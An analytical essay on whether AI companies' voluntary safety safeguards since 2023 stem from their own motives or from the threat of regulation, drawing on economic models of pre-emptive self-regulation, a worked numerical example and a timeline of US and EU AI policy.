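# Voluntary AI safeguards and the threat of regulation: who should get the credit

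## Two explanations of voluntary AI safeguards

On 21 July 2023 executives from seven American AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) came to the White House, where President Joe Biden announced safety promises the companies had made. They said they would test new models before release, protect them from theft and help the public tell AI-made images and sound from real ones. No American law required any of this. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) said that managing the risks would also take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told National Public Radio "we do need legislation", according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). The White House's text of the promises, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial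 intelligence companies* (2023), describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

A voluntary safeguard is a safety measure that a company adopts when no law in force requires it. AI developers have adopted many since 2023. The best known is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Governments were often threatening to legislate when companies adopted these measures, so it is hard to know whether the companies or the threat of regulation should get the credit.

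### The firm explanation

The firm explanation is that the company would have adopted the safeguard anyway, for its own reasons. There was decent evidence for this in July 2023. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already practised red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) described the package as formalising and expanding some measures that major firms were already taking.

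Even a purely selfish company would make some of the promises. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has copied the product. A developer therefore has reason to secure them even without the threat of regulation.

Several executives were asking for more regulation than anyone was proposing, which would be an odd way to avoid it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported a licensing regime and a national registry of high-risk systems, and said that Microsoft would make some commitments beyond the White House list, according to WTTW News' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Other Tech Companies Agree to AI Safeguards*. The law firm Morrison Foerster also judged, in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, that American legislators were still gathering information and were not close to a national AI law.

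### The threat explanation

The threat explanation is that the company adopted the safeguard because it expected regulation otherwise. A regulatory threat is the prospect, as the company sees it, that officials will impose a costlier rule if it does not act. The size of the threat depends on both how likely the rule is and how much it would cost, so the threat can be serious even when Congress is slow. By a crude calculation, a one-in-ten chance of a rule that would cost a billion dollars justifies spending up to a hundred million to eliminate that chance.

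The order of events in 2023 fits this reading. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that in April the White House cyber adviser Anne Neuberger met executives from several companies and urged them to consider watermarking, which marks content as AI-made. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met many of the executives who would return in July and warned them that industry was responsible for the safety of its products. The companies' July promises included watermarking, and a White House official told reporters that some of the commitments would change what the companies were doing.

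Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) describes a similar pattern from the years of argument over social media. When lawmakers proposed bills on political advertising, online privacy and content moderation, technology companies made new promises and the bills failed. When executives asked for rules, most companies had accepted that some regulation was coming and wanted it to include their ideas. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told National Public Radio that big companies like such arrangements because newcomers have no say in them. A request for regulation can therefore be both sincere and self-interested, which makes it weaker evidence of good motives than it looks.

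Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the state's power to legislate when that power backs private self-regulation. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl use "hierarchy" to mean the decisions of legislatures and executives. They argue that whether firms comply depends on how likely legislators are to carry out a threat and how they would do it. One of the studies they introduce covers the European paper and PVC industries, where the threat of legislation prompted firms to regulate themselves.

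The two explanations disagree about how much safety a company would choose if nobody threatened regulation. The firm explanation is that it would choose the safeguards it has now, while the threat explanation is that it would choose weaker ones and that officials deserve the credit for the difference. Both are partly right if a company would choose a fair amount of safety on its own but does more under pressure. As long as the threat exists, nobody can observe what the company would do without it.

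### What hangs on the choice

If the firm explanation is right, governments can largely trust the companies with good records, and a law would matter mainly for the rest. If the threat explanation is right, safeguards will probably last about as long as the threat does. Governments then have to keep the threat credible through elections and changes of opinion in Congress, or pass a law while they can. Linda Griffin, head of public policy at the software organisation Mozilla, wanted enforceable rules. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023), she called a promise without penalties or a watchdog a handshake agreement, and expected companies to break it.

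*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three from seeking much stricter regulation, most strongly when every company in an industry joined. AI may differ, but if the result carries over, people who credit companies for safeguards they promised under threat of regulation will tend to drop that threat.

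The opposite error is to credit officials with what companies would have done anyway. This matters most for codification, the writing of existing company practice into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills up to June 2026, finds that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. A law that mirrors industry practice may add nothing, or it may preserve a practice that companies were about to abandon. We can't tell which without some idea of *m*.

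### Heading off a law and preparing for one

Anticipatory compliance is the umbrella term for acting ahead of the law, and it covers two kinds of behaviour with opposite aims.

Pre-emptive self-regulation is voluntary action meant to make a law less likely or weaker. To head off legal restrictions, six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed in March 1995 to tighten their controls on selling and trading derivatives. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), which presents an economic model of the practice, opens by quoting the newspaper report of that agreement.

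Early compliance means acting before the deadline of a law that has passed or that the company firmly expects to pass. The company is preparing for a law that it doesn't expect to stop or doesn't want to. In July 2023 the European Union's AI Act was much further along than anything in Congress, and Bloomberg Government reported that European leaders saw a need for voluntary commitments before the law was in place. A developer that began preparing the safety documents it expected the Act to require would have been complying early.

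Officials have a claim to credit in both cases, but the claim is easier to check with early compliance, because anyone can compare the company's conduct with the statute. After successful pre-emption there is only a failed bill, and bills fail for many reasons. The company's incentives afterwards also differ. A company that adopted safeguards to stop a bill can relax them once the bill fails, whereas a company preparing for an enacted law has to continue unless legislators delay or repeal it.

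### Three kinds of voluntary arrangement

Environmental policy has the longest record of voluntary promises. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a study for the OECD, sorts these promises into three kinds by how much the government takes part.

In a unilateral commitment, firms set their own targets and checks and then tell the public. Most frontier safety frameworks are unilateral commitments. The leading case is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada in 1984. Canadian firms faced a threat of new legislation, consumer boycotts and local protest after a run of accidents, and by 1993 outside assessors were inspecting plants. The French industry adopted its version in 1990 with no such threat and no recent major accident. It only recommended the codes of practice and let companies report on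 themselves. The contrast suggests that pressure matters, but it cannot show how much of the pressure was regulatory, because the Canadian firms also faced pressure from local residents.

In a public voluntary scheme, a public body writes the standard and firms choose whether to adopt it. Under the 33/50 programme, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency began asking firms in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. According to the magazine Resources, laws already passed, including the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, clearly drove some of the cuts.

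In a negotiated agreement, government and industry bargain over a target, and the government generally promises not to introduce new legislation unless industry misses it. The threat of regulation is therefore openly part of the agreement. In 1996, German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2005, and the federal government announced that it would refrain from two planned measures, on waste heat and energy audits.

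The White House commitments of 2023 come closest to a negotiated agreement, but the government did not offer to hold off on regulation in return. An official told reporters that the commitments did not negate the need for legislation, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). The companies could still hope to benefit less directly, through goodwill, some influence over the eventual rules, or less urgency in Congress. Morrison Foerster thought the last of these was possible.

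### Motives that need no threat

Many things besides a coming law can make a company safer. Each raises *m* and is an alternative to the threat explanation.

- Customers may pay more for a product they think is cleaner or safer, one of several gains that Barth, Brau and colleagues, in *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, list for firms that make voluntary commitments.
- Liability gives companies a reason to keep up with their industry, because best practice can form the basis of a negligence suit, as Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, explains. This pressure comes from the state, but from law that already exists, so it counts for the firm explanation.
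- Staff are easier to recruit and keep at a company with a good reputation.
- Investors may fear the cost of an accident or a scandal. They may also resent money spent on preventing one.
- Rivals matter in two ways. Some firms in the 33/50 programme wanted to stand out from their competitors; an established company may also like a standard that smaller ones struggle to meet.
- Public campaigns can hurt a company directly, as the Canadian boycotts did, without any legislator lifting a finger.
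- Conviction is the simplest motive and the hardest to verify. The people who run a company may believe that its technology is dangerous and want to make it safe.

Some measures also save the firm money. Börkey and Lévêque call these "no regrets" measures and suspect that many industry programmes exist mainly to advertise such measures to the public and policy makers.

These motives are hard to separate from the threat of regulation because they tend to rise along with it. An accident that alarms customers also alarms legislators. Maxwell and colleagues use membership of conservation groups as their main indicator of the threat of regulation in each American state. This is a reasonable choice, but members of those groups also put pressure on companies through their purchases, lawsuits and protests.

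### Threats and safeguards since 2023

The threat of regulation facing AI developers has changed over time. Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 (Biden, 2023, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*). President Donald Trump revoked that order on returning to office, and in December 2025 he signed another that targeted state AI laws (Control Plane Labs, *They Asked for Regulation*). K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) follows the federal effort into the spring of 2026.

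| Date | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Biden and Harris meet AI executives at the White House | |
| July 2023 | | Seven companies make the White House commitments |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes its first frontier safety framework |
| October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI | |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI publishes its first frontier safety framework |
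| February 2024 | California legislators receive SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models | |
| May 2024 | | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order | |
| February 2025 | | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frontier safety frameworks |
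| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers | |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | |
| January 2026 | The Justice Department sets up a task force under that order | |
| March 2026 | The White House issues a National AI Policy Framework that imposes no obligations | |
| Later in 2026 | The prospect of federal rules returns | |

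### Five things to credit

Credit for a safeguard need not all go to one party, because at least five things about it can have separate causes.

The most basic fact to explain is that the safeguard exists. Companies were red-teaming their models before the White House asked them to, so officials can hardly claim to have invented the practice. When a safeguard is adopted is a separate question. If a company had meant to act for years but brought the measure forward because a president wanted something to announce, officials deserve credit for the time gained. That time is worth a good deal if a dangerous model would have come out in the meantime.

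Even when a company wants to adopt a safeguard, the safeguard's content may come from outside the company. Watermarking could be an example, since Neuberger raised it with executives three months before they promised it. How strict a safeguard is matters at least as much as what it contains, and the threat of regulation may be strong enough to produce a promise but too weak to produce a demanding one. Bloomberg Government noted that the 2023 promises obliged companies to report risks such as bias but not to eliminate them.

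The fifth is whether the safeguard lasts. A safeguard that a company adopted from conviction should remain after a bill fails. If the company adopted it to defeat the bill, that reason is gone once the bill fails, though customers who have come to expect the safeguard and staff whose jobs depend on it may keep it in place for some time.

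## How a threat of legislation leads firms to act first

Economists have modelled voluntary action under the threat of legislation since the 1990s, mostly with polluting factories in mind. The models are simple and can't by themselves settle who deserves credit for an AI safeguard. But they explain how a law that never passes can change what a company does, and we can check their predictions against the record.

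### The basic bargain

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) starts with one regulator and one firm. The regulator asks the firm to cut its pollution voluntarily. If they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a standard with probability p.

The firm compares the certain cost of the voluntary cut with the expected cost of the law, which is the law's cost multiplied by p, the probability that it passes. The firm will accept any voluntary cut that costs no more than the law's expected cost.

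Segerson and Miceli show that, with a single firm, there is always some level of voluntary action that both the firm and the regulator will accept. The firm gets a requirement laxer than the law would impose, and the regulator avoids the risk of getting neither a law nor an agreement. The more likely the law is to pass, the stricter the agreement generally is. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

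To apply this to AI companies, we have to add their motives for acting even without a threat. An easy way is to start the scale where the firm has already done everything that pays for itself, as Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) do in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*. Only effort beyond that point, the own-motive level m, then counts as a cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a single number measures how much safety a company provides. Left alone, the company would choose 4. A bill would require 10, and the company thinks the bill has a 25 per cent chance of passing. Each unit above 4 costs more than the last, with the total cost equal to the square of the distance from 4. One unit above 4 costs 1, two units cost 4, and the six units needed to reach 10 cost 36.

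The expected cost of refusing is a quarter of 36, or 9. A voluntary level of 7 is three units above 4 and also costs 9, so 7 is the most the company will accept. In general, with L for the standard in the bill and q for the voluntary level, the company accepts if

(q − m)² ≤ p × (L − m)²

and taking square roots gives

q ≤ m + √p × (L − m).

| Case | m | L | p | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
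| Own motives and a threat | 4 | 10 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Own motives, no threat | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| A threat, no own motives | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Own motives, a very faint threat | 4 | 10 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

In the last row, a 1 per cent chance of a law moves the company a tenth of the way to the standard, because the first steps beyond 4 cost so little. If every step cost the same, the company would accept only 5.5 at a probability of 25 per cent and 4.06 at 1 per cent. So whether a remote threat could have mattered depends partly on how quickly the costs of safety rise, and for most AI safeguards nobody outside the companies knows that.

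The example also assumes that agreement removes the threat completely. Suppose instead that it only halves the chance of the bill, from 25 to 12.5 per cent, and that the voluntary spending would count towards compliance if the bill passed anyway. The most the company will accept then drops from 7 to about 6.3. A government that openly plans to legislate regardless of what companies promise has less to offer them in return.

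These figures are ceilings. The company would rather do less, and how much less depends on bargaining. If the officials' loss is the square of the distance between the company's level and 10, then without an agreement they face a 75 per cent chance of a loss of 36, or an expected loss of 27. An agreement at 4.8 would leave them no worse off. Any level between 4.8 and 7 is therefore possible, and officials who bargain hard will get closer to 7. They would settle for less than 4.8 if pushing the bill through Congress takes time and favours.

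We therefore can't infer a company's motives from its safeguards alone. A company at level 5 might have an own-motive level of 5 and face no threat. It might have no motives of its own and be responding entirely to a 25 per cent chance of legislation. Or it might have an own-motive level of 4 and have negotiated level 5 with officials who could have got level 7. The later discussion of how to divide credit uses these numbers again.

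### Doing enough to keep citizens at home

Segerson and Miceli take the probability of a law as given, whereas Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett ask who would push for the law and model the answer as a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much to cut pollution. Citizens then see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If citizens organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory standard. Otherwise, the firms stay at the level they chose.

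Firms work backwards from the last stage. Citizens will organise only if they expect a law's benefits to exceed the cost of campaigning for it. Firms therefore cut pollution just enough that the further improvement from a law would not be worth a campaign. Firms have to cut more when organising costs less, and Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction with data from American states.

The outcome in this model is fairly good. Citizens could have fought and chose not to, so they are at least as well off as they would have been with a fight, and nobody has wasted money on lobbying. But this depends on citizens correctly judging how much the firms have done and how much a law would add. The experiments described earlier, in which fairly modest programmes dissuaded people from seeking much stricter rules, give some reason to doubt that they can.

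### A likelier law can produce less action

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best under a strong regulatory threat. The worked example is consistent with this, since a higher p always raises the ceiling. But Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that a higher p need not lead firms to do more.

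In the model, an environmental group must pay a fixed cost, k, to get a bill proposed. The bill would require abatement of 0.5 and passes with probability p. Abatement costs industry the square of its level, and industry has no reason of its own to abate. It cannot reverse any voluntary abatement. To keep the group out of politics, industry must voluntarily abate by at least 0.5 − k/p.

Put k at 0.05 and the formula gives the following results.

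| Chance the bill passes | Level that keeps the group out | Most industry would pay for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.19 | Industry acts |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.35 | Industry does nothing |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.47 | Industry acts |

The third column is the ceiling from the worked example, with m at zero and L at 0.5. When the bill is unlikely to pass, a small voluntary improvement is enough to keep the group from campaigning. When the bill is nearly certain to pass, industry would have to do almost as much anyway. In between, keeping the group out would take more than industry's ceiling, so industry takes its chances with the legislature. Unlike in Segerson and Miceli's bargain, the group never has to agree to anything. It can accept the voluntary improvement and still campaign for the law, so industry gains nothing from an improvement too small to keep the group out.

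Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as a law becomes more likely, there may be an early burst of voluntary action, then a lull, then a second burst. This pattern would make it harder to use dates to assign credit. If companies go quiet while a bill gathers support, it would be easy to conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the threat wasn't driving them.

Uncertainty about the threat can also either raise or lower voluntary action. Lyon and Maxwell ran simulations in which industry did not know how much a campaign would cost the group, with the bill's chance of passing fixed at 90 per cent. More uncertainty raised voluntary action from 0.32 to 0.37 when campaigns were expensive on average, because industry insured itself against a cheap one, but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.39 when campaigns were cheap on average. Companies may thus respond strongly to a threat that looks distant and ill-defined, as the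 threat of AI legislation often has looked.

### When one firm can leave the work to others

A law usually covers a whole industry, so every firm benefits when legislators drop it, including firms that did nothing to prevent it. Each firm is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. Segerson and Miceli find that this temptation can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) study the same problem when the government threatens an entire industry unless it meets a collective target.

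Ten companies like the one in the worked example might each agree to move to 7, at a cost of 9. A company that drops out saves 9 if the deal survives. If its departure wrecks the deal, it saves nothing, because it again faces the threatened legislation, at an expected cost of 9. The temptation to drop out therefore depends on whether a company thinks its own refusal would wreck the deal. That should make agreement easier among a handful of famous AI developers than among hundreds of chemical firms, though the same reasoning may not apply to smaller developers whose absence legislators may not notice.

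*Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) examines a case closer to AI transparency rules. Two firms compete for an investor's money, and each chooses how accurate its public reports will be, from no better than a coin toss to perfect. A regulator can impose a minimum standard, at a cost. Without that threat, the firms may tell the investor little or nothing useful. The threat leads them to disclose more, usually just enough that the remaining benefit of a rule no longer covers its cost.

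When regulation is expensive, two identical firms can hold it off by disclosing equally. When it is cheaper, they can deter the regulator only if one firm discloses more and the other free-rides. So a company may have better safeguards than its rivals because it ended up doing the work of keeping regulators away, not because it has better motives.

Suijs and Wielhouwer also find that a firm sometimes does more than it needs to deter the regulator. For investments of low or medium risk, the firm that discloses to prevent regulation may disclose everything. The investor is then better off under the threat of regulation than under the regulation itself.

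Before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, American firms already published a good deal of financial information voluntarily. Some scholars have taken this as proof that the market was working and the law was unnecessary. Others think that firms were trying to avert stricter regulation. Scholars still disagree ninety years later, and voluntary AI safeguards raise the same question of credit. In the early 1990s, firms disclosed more about their environmental liabilities when the Securities and Exchange Commission threatened to act, but they still didn't disclose enough, and further rules followed in 1996.

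### Early action can weaken the threat

So far the officials have been rather passive. Fleckinger and Glachant let them choose how hard to push for a law, and this changes the conclusion about voluntary action. In their game, the firm first decides whether to act unilaterally. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement. If that fails, the regulator goes to the legislature, where more effort (gathering evidence, persuading members) raises the probability of passing a law.

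The regulator pushes for a law until further effort is no longer worthwhile. The law is worth less if the firm has already done part of what the law would require, so the regulator pushes less. A firm that acts early therefore makes the law less likely, even without lobbying.

In the worked example, a law would spare officials a loss of 36 when the company is at 4, and they push until the chance of passage is 25 per cent. If the company moves to 5 before talks begin, a law would spare officials a loss of only 25. Assuming the effort required rises with the square of the probability, they will then push only as far as 17 per cent. The most the company would accept in an agreement falls from 7 to about 6.7. Moving to 5 early puts no extra burden on the company, since it would have had to go beyond 5 anyway.

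Early action also raises the minimum that officials will accept in the talks, because they already have a 5. A company that expects to get its way in the talks therefore has no reason to act early. Fleckinger and Glachant find that the firm acts early only when the regulator is a strong negotiator.

Whether society gains depends on what officials do next. If they negotiate an agreement, the firm's early action leaves society worse off because the agreement is weaker than it would have been. If they can only legislate, early action leaves society better off, because officials could push as hard for the bill as before, and if it fails, the company is at 5 instead of 4. In a variant where officials can change how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass, early action doesn't change welfare.

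The White House commitments of July 2023 fall between these cases, because officials negotiated them but did not promise to hold off on legislation. Fleckinger and Glachant's warning applies to the extent that officials treated the commitments as a substitute for a law. If legislation looks unlikely after companies have acted, their action may be the reason, so a fair estimate of the threat has to use what they expected beforehand.

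### Which threats companies believe

These models take the probability of a law as given. Guy Halfteck, a legal scholar, examined where that probability comes from, using ten case studies of American legislators who threatened to act unless someone changed their conduct. According to Halfteck (2006), *Legislative Threats*, and later work on the same theory, a threat must be credible, meaning that its targets believe the legislators will really try to pass the law, and the law must be likely enough to pass if they do try.

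A senator in the minority may sincerely intend to legislate but lack the votes, while a committee chair with plenty of votes may be bluffing. The worked example therefore multiplies a 50 per cent chance that legislators will try by a 50 per cent chance that they would succeed, which gives the 25 per cent.

Halfteck considers three things that can make a threat credible: a commitment the legislators have already made, their reputation, and emotion. Angry legislators may carry out a threat even when they have little to gain. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* adds that a government may sometimes do best to regulate with a probability below 100%. Such a threat is credible because the government has no reason to abandon it later.

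Companies can also lobby to change the probability that a law passes. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models that probability as the result of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists, and a worthwhile voluntary agreement still emerges. But lobbying can partly replace safeguards. A company that lobbied the chance of the bill down from 25 per cent to 1 per cent would lower its own ceiling on safeguards from 7 to 4.6. Anyone assessing a company's safeguards should therefore look at what it was telling legislators at the time.

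The existence of a government programme doesn't prove that there was a threat behind it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, points out that governments may offer firms publicity and technical help because political opposition has blocked stronger measures. A signing ceremony with the president can therefore take place either because the government is in a strong position or because Congress won't act.

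### Whether officials should rule by threat

The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threats are sometimes the right tool, at least for regulatory agencies, and are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. A formal rule made at that point might lock in a mistake for years, while doing nothing would leave the public without a voice as the industry forms its habits. A warning is quick to issue and, Wu thinks, usually easy to withdraw.

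Wu's examples include a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users. The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Madison River settled in less than a month and paid $15,000.

Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, calls this government by protection racket. Courts later found that the commission had no power to make such rules, so Madison River had given in to a demand without legal force. Brito also says that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start making a rule and then stop. Officials who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to issue a good threat. And a company cannot safely ignore a threat, because otherwise the agency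 would have no reason to make it.

Brito's cautionary tale is Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets. After reports that children had swallowed them, the maker changed its labels and worked with the Consumer Product Safety Commission on a recall. Brito says the commission's threats drove the company out of business anyway.

The point about inquiries is weaker than it looks, at least for AI. Brito himself reports that the communications commission opened its inquiry three years after Powell's speech and adopted a formal rule only in 2010. AI developers replace their leading models several times in that period. The point about mistakes is stronger. If officials deserve credit for a good safeguard that their threat produced, they also deserve blame for a useless one and for the loss of whatever else the company would have done with the money.

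Halfteck is closer to Brito on whether threats are legitimate. A legislator who gets results by threat needs no majority, faces no presidential veto and leaves the courts no statute to review. He concludes that the long-term damage outweighs the benefits, and would prefer laws that take effect after a delay and lapse if set conditions are met. More recently, Lawfare has described American universities and law firms making purportedly voluntary deals with the Trump administration in return for relief from executive action. Hardly anyone would think those institutions wanted the terms.

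Wu defends threats because they change what companies do, and Brito objects to them for the same reason. That shared premise matters most for the question of who should get the credit.

### Models of AI development

Formal work on AI has mostly examined what makes developers keep their safety promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers for a large prize. A safe developer pays extra and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

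If an unsafe developer is one and a half times as fast as a safe one, and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, both developers would do better if both were safe, yet each is tempted to cut corners. When the risk is higher, safety is in each developer's own interest. At lower risks, developers do better by cutting corners, and punishing everyone who does so holds back useful innovation.

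Han and colleagues then let the developers in their model promise each other to be safe. The other developer or an outside institution punishes only those who break the promise. This reduces unsafe behaviour in the troublesome range without penalising honest risk-takers elsewhere. But when the punishment is inefficient, some developers promise safety and cheat. The model therefore supports attaching penalties to promises, and most AI commitments since 2023 have had none. The model leaves out harm to people outside the race, so its conclusion that low-level risk is tolerable shouldn't be applied to accidents that could hurt the public.

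Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that expecting a law does not always make companies safer. In the case they analyze, one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. If the government sets a low minimum safety standard for the specialist alone, the builder can stop investing in safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference.

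In a simple case of Laufer and colleagues' model, the builder and the specialist equally share revenue of 2 for each unit of safety, and each company's cost is the square of its contribution. Without regulation, each contributes 0.5 and the product reaches a safety level of 1. With a floor of 0.9 for the specialist, the builder contributes nothing and the specialist stops at 0.9, so the regulation makes the product less safe. They also find that well-chosen standards for both companies can leave both better off, since each can then rely on the other to do its part. This is another reason a developer might sincerely ask for regulation, and in that case the prospect of a law doesn't threaten it.

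### What each explanation predicts

The firm explanation and the threat explanation lead to different predictions about four things outsiders can check. They differ most on strictness. A company trying to avoid a law has no reason to go beyond what the law would require, so a safeguard stricter than any bill in prospect suggests the company had its own motives. A company's response when the threat fades is nearly as informative. In the worked example, a company driven partly by the threat would fall back from 7 towards 4. Lyon and Maxwell rule this out by assuming that firms cannot reverse what they have done. That assumption is reasonable for a chimney scrubber, but less so for an AI safety policy, which a company can quickly rewrite.

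| What to look at | Firm explanation | Threat explanation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Safeguards follow new capabilities, accidents, customers' demands or the company's own plans | Safeguards follow a rise in the likelihood or cost of a law | Companies may go quiet while a law becomes likelier, as Lyon and Maxwell show |
| Strictness | Each company settles at its own level, which may exceed anything in a bill | Companies do about enough to stop the law and stay below its standard | Hard bargaining by a company can hide a strong threat |
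| Who joins | Companies with the strongest motives of their own, including some that no bill would cover | Companies that the law would cost most, or whose refusal would sink the deal | Under a threat, identical companies may behave differently because one free-rides |
| When the threat fades | Safeguards stay | Safeguards weaken towards the own-motive level | Companies may keep safeguards that are costly to undo, or that they expect to need when the threat returns |

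## Measuring the regulatory threat that AI developers perceived

To test those predictions, we need to know how large a threat of regulation each company perceived when it chose the safeguard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but a developer choosing its safeguards that July couldn't know he would. If its executives thought the bill had an even chance of becoming law, they had reason to act on that estimate. A company that adopts a safeguard because it fears a bill with no chance of becoming law is still responding to the threat of regulation.

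Hindsight also misleads if, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the company's own early action made the law less likely.

Likelihood and cost need separate estimates because they often move in opposite directions. Legislators win votes for a bill by making it cheaper to obey. Suppose the sponsors in the worked example lower the bill's standard from 10 to 7 and its chance of passing rises from 25 to 60 per cent. The company's expected cost of refusing falls from 9 to 5.4, and the most it will accept voluntarily falls from 7 to about 6.3. Measuring the threat only by the bill's chance of passing would show it more than doubling, even though it fell.

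Anthropic worked on amendments to SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reports that the amendments clarified that a company would not be punished unless its model harmed the public. Changes like that make a bill easier to pass and less threatening to developers.

### Which threats leave a record

In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) argues that officials with power over a company threaten it whenever they suggest, through words or actions, that it should behave differently, even if they mention no penalty. He classifies threats as public or private and as formal or informal, and there are examples of all four combinations in AI.

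| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Public | SB 1047 | Biden's remark in July 2023 that AI would take "some new laws" |
| Private | What officials told executives at the White House in May 2023 | What President Trump told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over dinner in September 2026 |

Public, formal threats are the easiest to study, and private conversations are the hardest. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Trump and Amodei reportedly discussed AI regulation over dinner, but that the details never came out.

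To find out how much outsiders miss, Álvarez Ugarte examined 92 events from 2021 that the trial court described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over federal pressure on social media companies. About 73 per cent were private contacts (51 emails, 14 meetings and two calls). The rest were 23 public statements, a deposition and a formal request for information.

I would not apply the 73 per cent figure to AI. The case concerned what people could post online, the Supreme Court's majority found the evidence lacking, and critics say the trial court misrepresented some of the messages. Calls also leave less of a trace than emails. But the record suggests that public evidence can badly understate a threat. Public criticism may partly make up for this, because it often accompanies private pressure. For example, two days before Biden said in July 2021 that social media platforms were "killing people",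 a White House official sent Facebook an angry email demanding answers.

### The stage a bill has reached

The simplest measure of a bill's chance of becoming law is how far it has got. Álvarez Ugarte thinks it reasonable to assume that officials who have taken formal steps are more committed than those who have only talked. With enough past bills, we can estimate the probability that a bill at each stage will become law. Newsom vetoed about 18 per cent of the nearly 1,000 bills that legislators passed in the final days of their 2024 session, according to CalMatters. On that record, SB 1047 had about an 82 per cent chance of becoming law when it reached his desk.

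That figure was much too high, because the state's largest companies do not fight over most bills. After the veto on 30 September, the measure was too low, because the bill's chance fell to zero but developers still had reason to worry about regulation from California. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) records that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto and immediately began work with legislators and experts on new guardrails.

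Governments can also act without a bill, so a count of bills in Congress can miss part of the threat. In June 2026, for example, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable, Anthropic's new model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all public access, including inside the United States, according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*.

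### Forecasts and prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on an event, and the price serves as a rough probability. Before Newsom decided on SB 1047, prices in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, implied a 77 per cent chance of a veto and a 23 per cent chance that the bill would become law, either with his signature (17 per cent) or without it (6 per cent).

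At another point forecasters had been close to evenly split on whether Newsom would veto the bill. In an online discussion titled *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant asked why anyone would go so far above a base rate of about 15 per cent. Another replied that Newsom wanted to be president and would take the blame personally if he didn't veto it.

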